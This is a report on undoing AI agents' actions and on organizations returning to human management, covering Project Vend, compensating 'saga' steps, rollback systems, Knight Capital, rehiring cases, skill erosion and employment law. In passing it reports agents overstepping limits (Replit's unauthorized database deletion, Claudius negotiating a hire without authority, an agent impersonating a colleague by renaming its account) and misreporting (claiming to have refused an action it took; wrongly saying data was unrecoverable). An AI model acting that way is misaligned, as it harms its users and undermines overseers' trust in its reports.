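In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, lost money at first, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models, better tools and stricter instructions largely ended the loss-making weeks. The business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

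Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to set targets and rule on concessions to customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A reviewer that shares the blind spots of the agent it reviews adds little, much like the second Uber employee, who read the same file as the first.

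People had to stop several of the agents' plans. Claudius and Seymour were ready to fix a price for onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Both mistakes were easy to correct because someone stepped in before the contract or the job began. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a human before it bought anything.

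Andon Labs has since given agents much more to run. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. Within two weeks of the opening, Luna had made mistakes in employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, including one for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at one of the company's cafés advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Andon Labs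 has built in protections for the workers its agents employ.

Surplus candles are easy to notice, and the shop can sell them cheaply or ask the supplier to take them back. Wrongly rejecting a barista is a mistake that is much harder to notice and correct, as it is in other hiring. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than those in Project Vend, which are more than a year old. But *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once an agent has taken it. Only changes to the tools and the workflow can do that, such as adding a cancel function or moving the irreversible steps to the end.

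### What to prepare before the agent acts

Suppose an online retailer lets an agent set its prices every night. One night the agent misreads a supplier's file and prices 4,000 products too low. An employee notices at eight in the morning, when 900 orders have arrived and the warehouse has shipped 600 of them. The orders are underpriced by an average of €20 each.

The retailer first needs to know what the agent did. An action log records every change with its time, the old value and the new one. The retailer can use it with the order records to identify the 4,000 products and the 900 customers. The retailer's own systems should write this log, because an agent's account of its work can be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

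An agent can also be wrong about whether the damage can be repaired. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database without permission from its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him the data couldn't be restored. But the deletion could be reversed using saved checkpoints, as Replit told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, and the company has since made the agent consult its documentation on such questions. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

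A checkpoint is one kind of saved state, a copy made before the agent acted. A retailer can undo an agent's price changes within seconds by loading yesterday's price list. But if one of its buyers has corrected 50 other prices since then, loading the whole list would erase her corrections too.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small text files. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text but deleted what someone else had written since. A method that compared the saved, changed and current versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The retailer could more simply restore only the prices that still have the value the agent gave them.

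Waghmare and Sufi also set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The retailer's price list meets the first two conditions but stopped meeting the third when the first customer placed an order.

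The retailer could have limited the damage with a staged release, in which the agent changes 40 prices on the first night and the rest only after a check. If customers order all the products about equally often, 40 wrong prices would have brought in 9 orders instead of 900. IT Brew describes a similar precaution at a cleaning company, where an agent might overwrite good records of completed jobs. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. A staged release works less well for errors that take weeks to show, because the first stage will look fine when it is checked.

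The retailer could also have delayed the effect of the orders. If the warehouse had held all overnight orders until nine o'clock, the retailer could still have cancelled all 900. However, orders placed on normal nights would also have been delivered slightly later.

Spending limits cap the loss, but a limit on each action isn't enough. An agent that may cut any price by at most 30% can still cut 4,000 prices by 30%. A limit of €1,000 on the total discount given in one night would have stopped sales after about 50 orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how organizations control what agents may do, and lists cumulative limits among the main unsolved problems. It also calls for people to be able to trace every important action to the person who delegated it and to contest it afterwards. Few of the documented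 deployments it found do this reliably.

### Pairing each step with one that offsets it

Restoring the price list does nothing about the 900 orders. For these the retailer needs compensating actions, and a 1987 idea from database research helps to organize them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with operations that take hours or days. A database usually locks the data an operation uses until it has finished, which in such cases would hold up everyone else. They proposed splitting the operation into short steps that take effect immediately, and called the whole sequence a saga. Each step *T* has a compensating step *C*. If the saga has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

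*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A compensating step offsets the original one without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline bookings to explain why. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a customer makes another, and ten more people book before she cancels. If the system restored the old count of 40, it would lose the other ten reservations. Instead, it has to subtract one from the current 51, which leaves 50.

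The retailer could treat each order as a saga with four steps.

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Reserve the item | Release it for sale |
| Charge the customer | Refund the customer |
| Print the shipping label | Cancel the label |
| Hand the parcel to the courier | Ask the customer to send it back |

The reverse order matters because if the retailer released the item before cancelling the label, it might sell the item to a second customer while the warehouse was sending it to the first. The retailer also has to store the program code for the compensating steps safely. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the system needs this code after a crash, whereas an ordinary database can undo an unfinished operation from its log.

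For the 300 unshipped orders, the retailer can run the first three compensating steps if its terms of sale and consumer law allow it to cancel. These customers get their money back but lose the bargain, and a few may have passed up a good offer elsewhere. Giving each customer a €5 voucher would cost €1,500.

The fourth compensating step depends on the customer's cooperation, so the retailer can't count on it for the 600 shipped orders. Even when the customer cooperates, if collecting and repacking a parcel costs €12, the retailer saves only €8 of the €20 it undercharged, and annoys someone who did nothing wrong. It will probably do better to absorb the loss of 600 × €20 = €12,000, which brings the total to €13,500 with the vouchers. If the warehouse had held all the orders until nine, the total would have been €4,500 for 900 vouchers.

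So the handover to the courier should come last, and only after a check of all the earlier steps. Writing out the table is useful because it shows which step has no good counterpart while there is still time to move it.

### Undo systems built for agents

Few agent systems can undo what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory. Mechanisms for reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were even rarer.

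In *GoEX*, an early design for undoing agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to read the code it proposes to run, so a person should check the result afterwards and undo it if necessary. Their system could, for instance, copy an email before an agent deletes it. For actions that can't be undone, they rely on "damage confinement". For example, a cautious user might let the agent read email but not send any, because nobody can recall an email some time after sending it.

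More recent systems differ in how much they rely on the language model to recover from its own failures. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a model writes the compensating steps when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that keeps a log outside the model and undoes the steps from last to first. The paper argues that asking a model to reason its way out of a failure is expensive and makes made-up answers more likely. The Replit case supports the second approach, at least for important actions.

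*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines saved states with compensating actions. The software takes snapshots of the files and running programs on the agent's own computer. It also intercepts the agent's requests to an outside database and saves the original rows before the agent changes them. To roll back, it reverses the database changes from last to first and then restores the local snapshot, so a report on the computer can't contradict the database. In tests on administrative and database tasks, this added only 1–3% to the time needed.

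Planarian refuses any request it can't compensate for, which is safe but would rule out shipping a parcel. Guo and colleagues have built the remote part only for databases. They also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, and the buyer who corrected 50 prices at seven o'clock would break that assumption.

An agent can do damage while trying to recover from an error. Suppose it charges a customer's card but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges her twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 office tasks, each with and without a fault of this kind. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the fault-free runs. The table covers only runs in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong.

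| What happened after a lost confirmation | Tasks completed without duplicates or omissions |
|---|---|
| The agent tried again | 21% |
| It sent a reference number with each request, and some services checked for repeats | 33% |
| Every service checked for repeats | 97% |

A service that checks the reference number carries out a repeated request only once. The models were the same in all three rows, so the improvement came from the services, as *Revisable by Design* would predict. Twelve tasks are too few to say how large the effect would be in an ordinary company. Reference numbers didn't help when the fault occurred halfway through a change with several parts. On the four tasks that tested this, agents that simply retried or sent reference numbers never recovered, while those that first checked what had already happened recovered in 26% of cases.

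Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not always remove the cause of its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse the records of 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had received evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

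Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's original name, and the false name could have misled everyone else in the company.

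An organization might hope to avoid such trouble by letting agents act freely when an action is easy to undo and requiring approval otherwise. This requires knowing which actions are easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to reverse, which includes sending content to outsiders. But when one of the two reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same, and nearly all the changes rated the tool as less reversible.

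Using the ratings would not have saved reviewers any work either. On the records of 1,209 harmless runs, a rule based partly on the ratings would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that requires approval before any change. The rule based partly on ratings did better on runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 cases where it could be tested, while the simpler rule flagged 18. The entire gain came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

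### When the other party has relied on the action

An agent's owner may want to reverse a deal that the other party wants to keep. Stock markets faced this problem long before language models. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that Knight had installed new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

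During the incident, Knight's staff made matters worse by going back to the previous version. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it, and orders then activated the obsolete code on those servers too. Knight needed a way to stop the trading, but it had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't halt trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them.

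When the orders stopped, Knight had a net $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. In other stocks, it had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. If the exchanges had cancelled all the mistaken trades, Knight would have avoided this loss.

Markets limit the cancellation of trades because the other party has often already acted on them. Suppose an investor sold Knight 1,000 shares at $11 and spent the $11,000 on another stock. By the afternoon, the price of the shares she sold is back at $10. If the exchange cancelled her sale, she would get back shares worth $10,000 instead of the $11,000, and would still have to pay for the other stock. Someone who bought from Knight may have resold the shares within seconds, so cancelling the purchase would disrupt the resale too.

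Cancelling Knight's trades would not have undone all the harm either. According to the SEC, the price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors therefore got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones, even if they never traded with Knight.

A firm that could freely cancel its mistaken transactions would also have a reason to keep the profitable ones and cancel the rest. The case for cancelling is stronger when the other party must have noticed the error. A customer who buys a €900 laptop for €9 can hardly be surprised when the shop cancels. But the retailer's customers underpaid by €20 on average, which probably looked like an ordinary discount.

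*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", which would include tools for undoing an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Some of this already exists, since banks can void fraudulent payments. But online merchants may resist, because they can't predict demand if an unknown share of orders might later be reversed. Governments might then have to intervene, as the United States did by giving credit card holders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. Agents could make such disputes much more common.

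Easy reversal could also make people careless. If a merchant bears the cost whenever an agent orders the wrong thing, the agent's user has less reason to supervise it. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, where the user pays premiums or a share of the cost. If a reversed order costs the merchant €15, for example, charging the user €10 would leave most of the cost with the person who could have prevented the mistake. Rollback cannot undo an injury caused by a robot under an agent's control, so only prevention or compensation is possible.

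The two sides can also agree in advance on the conditions for undoing an action. Chan and colleagues give the example of two agents whose deal becomes void if an independent monitor finds that one manipulated the other. The online retailer could more simply tell customers at checkout that orders placed overnight become final at nine in the morning. A customer would then know to keep her old kettle until the order is final.

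## Can an organization return to human management?

Rolling back an agent's actions leaves the agent in charge. An organization may also want to stop using the agent, because the supplier has closed, the price has tripled or the decisions have turned out badly. Most companies known to have reversed a decision to replace people with AI kept the AI and added some people. An accounting firm that switched its software off found that its staff had forgotten how to do the work.

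The retailer in the first section no longer had anyone who knew how to staff its 40 shops by hand. If a weekly rota takes six hours per shop, doing this by hand would take 240 hours a week, or about six full-time people the retailer no longer employs. They would have to know how many staff a shop needs on a wet Saturday, and they would need readable records of contracts, qualifications and promises such as "never on Thursdays". If the program stored only a preference score for each worker, such as 0.73, they could do little with it. If head office had transferred the power to approve overtime from shop managers to the program, it would have to return that power to the managers. The retailer could avoid most of this by switching to another supplier's program, provided that program can read the old data. A business that an AI agent has run since it opened has no earlier practice to return to.

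### Companies that brought people back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI* reports that their union said call volumes were growing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant.

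The bank blamed an assessment that had overlooked relevant business considerations, but that doesn't establish whose account of the calls was right. It let the 45 workers choose to keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave (HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The reversal was fairly easy because it came within weeks, while the workers could still carry on in their jobs. Even so, the union's national secretary told The Nightly that the workers had spent those weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that the 45 jobs were only half of the 90 the bank had planned to cut.

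Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a much weaker example of a return. Fortune (2024) reported that its headcount had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly because people left and Klarna didn't replace them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it still wasn't replacing other employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

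The recruits were students, professionals and entrepreneurs, meant partly to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna already used, according to CX Dive. The chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, in early 2024, and still handled two-thirds of inquiries after Klarna announced its change of course. So Klarna seems to have changed who did the human share of the work without increasing that share. Siemiatkowski said the change did not necessarily mean mass rehiring, as ITPro noted. Klarna also reported that response times had improved by 82% and repeat problems had fallen by 25% since the chatbot's launch. These self-reported figures are hard to reconcile with its admission about quality.

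Ford's reversal took longer. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had relied too much on AI for quality control and had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that some were former employees and others came from suppliers. They review designs, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that don't work well. Ford also kept its AI inspection system, which uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Quartz (2026) reports that many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge. Ford could hire some of them back, but that option disappears as people retire.

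Ford's chief executive says lower warranty and recall costs have helped the company by "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars, a figure that doesn't account for what the engineers cost. Ford also rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power. But Ford had changed much else in its quality control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the engineers. It still expected warranty and material costs of more than $1 billion in 2026.

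These companies had used AI to answer customers or check designs and parts, not to manage staff, so the cases are better evidence of how companies bring back workers than of how they would bring back managers.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are, as KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, acknowledges. SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and staff, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, published that month (SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026)). Of the Americans, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). That figure can't be right as it stands, because applied to about 160 million employed Americans it would mean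 roughly 30 million people, whereas the Associated Press puts the number affected by AI job cuts in the tens of thousands. Respondents may have counted milder experiences, such as losing one task to AI, or answered carelessly.

The survey may be more useful on what people would want before going back. Of those who said their employer had asked them to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, a consultancy, expects companies to reverse half of their AI layoffs, but offshore or at lower wages. If this forecast is right, many of the jobs will return but go to different people.

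### An accounting firm that switched its software off

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm bought a program that calculated how its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value and filled in the tax reports. The rules are complicated, and accounting and tax law treat the same asset differently. The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they remained legally responsible for them.

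In 2015 managers decided to replace the program with a general system to simplify the firm's IT. They did not realize how much specialized work the old program did, and the new system had no functions for it. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. When the researchers first visited, in November 2016, three experienced accountants were struggling with work that one of the firm's managers had expected software to do for them. They relearned it slowly, by doing it. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the disruption caused major problems for clients.

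As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant the program's expert user, who attended outside courses and taught the others. But one colleague recalled often not listening, because the software had already worked everything out. The expert was unhappy with the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge with them. The program could also show how it reached its results, but the accountants rarely checked.

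The case rests mainly on interviews, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before 2008. Spreadsheets would have been slower than the software even for accountants who had forgotten nothing, so lost skill explains only part of their difficulty. Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left his team unprepared.

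### Doctors with and without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the date determined at random whether the AI was on or off. The study compared only examinations done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

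*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

| Examinations in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
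|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian design more closely matches the situation of an organization that wants to stop using AI altogether. Its weaknesses are that the doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye and that some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase.

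The drop in the Polish study may not reflect a loss of skill. Randomizing the dates made days with and without AI comparable, but not the months before and after AI was introduced. In the later months the centres did 1,382 examinations, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the result, and that three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly so after adjustment. This counts against lost skill as the whole explanation, since a busier schedule could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. *Augmentation or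 erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to management, because there seem to be no comparable measurements of managers or caseworkers. The doctors still steered the instrument and looked at the screen themselves while the AI marked suspicious spots, but the accounting program did the whole job for seven years. I expect software that delivers a finished rota, as the accounting program delivered finished work, to erode more skill than software that only flags a few workers for a supervisor's attention, as the medical AI flagged spots for doctors. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania caught many wrong scores, but they had learned to screen calls before the software arrived.

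### Which skills are worth keeping?

Drawing on industrial control rooms and aircraft, Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. This suggests that workers who can take over from automated systems may be hard to replace. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the unusual and difficult cases. Operators then lose the practice they used to get from ordinary cases. They need that practice because people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn whether their ideas work by trying them. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from the manual era, which their successors never acquire. More reliable automation can make the problem worse because operators get even less practice when it rarely fails.

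An AI system might write a shop's staff rota for the 50 ordinary weeks of the year and leave the manager to write it for the two weeks when half the staff have flu.

Organizations have given up many skills without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention the replacement of cursive writing by typing and the use of automatic gearboxes. Practising an obsolete skill takes time from learning a useful one. In their view, losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand and can't respond if the automation fails.

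Whether an organization should keep practicing a management skill also depends on how long it can go without the skill and whether it can buy it elsewhere. Hardly any firm needs staff who can calculate a payroll by hand. If its payroll provider fails, a firm can repeat last month's payments, correct them later and hire one of many competing providers. It has no similar temporary fix for deciding whether a harassment complaint justifies a dismissal, and an outsider would not know the people involved. Judging evidence and hearing someone's side are therefore better candidates for regular practice than arithmetic.

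Suppose the retailer's scheduling program has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable each year. Managers who never practise writing rotas by hand would need eight weeks to produce decent ones, while managers who do would need one. If each week of bad rotas costs €30,000 in overtime and lost sales, practice saves an average of 0.05 × 7 × €30,000 = €10,500 a year. Writing one week's rotas by hand in all 40 shops takes 240 hours, which costs €6,000 at €25 an hour. Doing this once a year is worthwhile if it is enough to maintain the skill, which is a guess. Doing it every month would cost €72,000 a year, more than it would save.

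### Practice, reserved cases and exit clauses

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A period of manual operation also reveals missing records and permissions, which a training course would not. The accounting firm's courses failed partly because nobody had to use what they taught. If the accountants had taken turns preparing a few clients' reports by hand, the firm would have had several people who could do the work when its expert left.

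An organization can also reserve a share of its cases for people all year round, but the Polish study suggests this may not be enough on its own. After AI was introduced, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If reliance on AI caused the drop, doing nearly half the examinations without AI was not enough to prevent it. Reserved cases probably help more if people find out how their decisions turned out.

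Giving some live cases to staff raises a question of fairness when the software is more accurate, because the people in those cases would get worse decisions so that staff can practise. For dismissals and benefit claims, staff could instead work through closed cases with the outcome hidden, then compare their answers with it. This wouldn't affect anyone's case, but staff would get no practice in talking to the person concerned.

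The retailer's contract with its supplier has to provide the protections that practice can't. The retailer needs the right to export its data in a form that people and other programs can read, including the inputs and reasons behind past decisions as well as the finished rotas. It should try the export while relations with the supplier are still good. After either side ends the contract, the service also needs to continue until the retailer's managers can take over. If they need eight weeks and the supplier can leave with 30 days' notice, the shops will have almost four weeks without proper rotas. A long notice period is little help if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the retailer should also keep a recent copy of the data on its own computers.

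## What does the law require, and does it reach nominal review?

Most laws on automated decisions require employers to involve a person, but few set out how much that person has to do. Whether a nominal reviewer is enough depends largely on how each law defines the software's role in the decision. EU privacy law covers decisions based "solely" on software, so adding a person can take a decision outside that law. The EU's rules for platforms also cover decisions that software merely supported, so adding a reviewer doesn't affect most of the worker's rights.

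Ines, a hypothetical warehouse worker, packs orders using a scanner that keeps losing its connection. Software counts the minutes the scanner sits idle, so it records her as idle while she is working. It gives her a low score and recommends dismissing her. A personnel officer looks at the score and a chart of idle minutes, and approves the dismissal in 30 seconds.

Amazon's warehouse software used a similar measure, the time each worker's scanner was idle. SmarterArticles reports that between August 2017 and September 2018 the company dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff.

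### A human decision beforehand

Article 22 of the GDPR, the law at issue in the Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola, gives people a right not to face decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Losing a job is clearly a significant effect, so Ines's case depends on whether the officer's 30 seconds count as human involvement.

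Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's fraud reviewers. But Ines would first have to find out what the officer looked at and for how long, which only her employer knows.

The EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the lender could have claimed that its staff had decided, while SCHUFA, which alone knew how the score worked, would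 have had no duties under Article 22.

This helps Ines most if her employer bought the score from another company. If the employer runs the software itself, it can't shift responsibility to a second company, and a court is less certain to treat the score and the dismissal as separate decisions. The SCHUFA test also depends on how strongly the reviewer draws on the score, and a reviewer who checks every case thoroughly and nearly always agrees with good software may draw on it as strongly as one who just clicks "approve".

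In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that an organization could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer could then more easily defend a fully automated decision, though it would still have to let the worker contest it. Parliament and the member states were still discussing the proposal in 2026.

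The UK deals with nominal review more directly. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes automated assessments of someone's performance at work. The officer's approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organization informs people and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So even if Ines showed that the officer's review was nominal, her employer might still have been allowed to dismiss her automatically.

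The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform therefore could not let its software block a courier and have a person review the case afterwards. But the rule does not describe how the person should decide, so a platform could argue that a 30-second review is enough.

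### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). No other US state has such a ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

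The bill's author cited a case that involved no human decision. A data error led an employer's system to end a software developer's employment and lock him out of his office and workstation. He missed three weeks of paid work before the company resolved it, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), which analyzes a June draft of the bill.

A different rule applies to Ines's case because the officer approved the decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on the software's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The enacted text does not require independent evidence, because the reviewer may also use the data that produced the output, which for Ines is the record of idle minutes. The software calculated her score from that record, so the officer can confirm within seconds that the two match, without anyone having to test the scanner.

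A court might still read "corroborate" strictly, because the word normally means confirming something with further evidence. An employer could reply that legislators considered a stricter text and dropped it. California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis of an earlier version, describes a rule that required an independent investigation whenever software merely assisted a decision. By June, the test was whether an employer "primarily relies" on the software. Legislators next removed workers' right to sue and then narrowed several other parts of the bill, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

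| | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Human check | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the software's own data |
| Data the worker can request | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Can workers sue under it? | Yes | No |

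Ride-hail drivers who work as independent contractors therefore seem to have lost the protection they would have had in June. The law also does not cover rejected job applications or non-disciplinary cuts in hours.

It also does not define "primarily relies". Ines's employer could say that the score was one factor among several and that the officer's judgement counted just as much. If that is true, the employer does not have to corroborate anything. But in a case brought by officials, once they show that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A record of a 30-second approval would make the first hard to prove.

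### An explanation

The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. The court held that people must get an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessor actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the assessor claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. But the right is certain to apply only to solely automated decisions, so Ines's employer could again point to the officer.

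Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts. If the platform suspends or closes a worker's account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people in ordinary jobs. It applies to decisions based on output from a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation based on personal traits, and performance monitoring. The employer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the officer's approval would not take this right away from Ines. But the Act generally does not cover software that only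 follows rules written by people. If the warehouse program just flags everyone with more than 40 idle minutes a day, she may have no right to this explanation.

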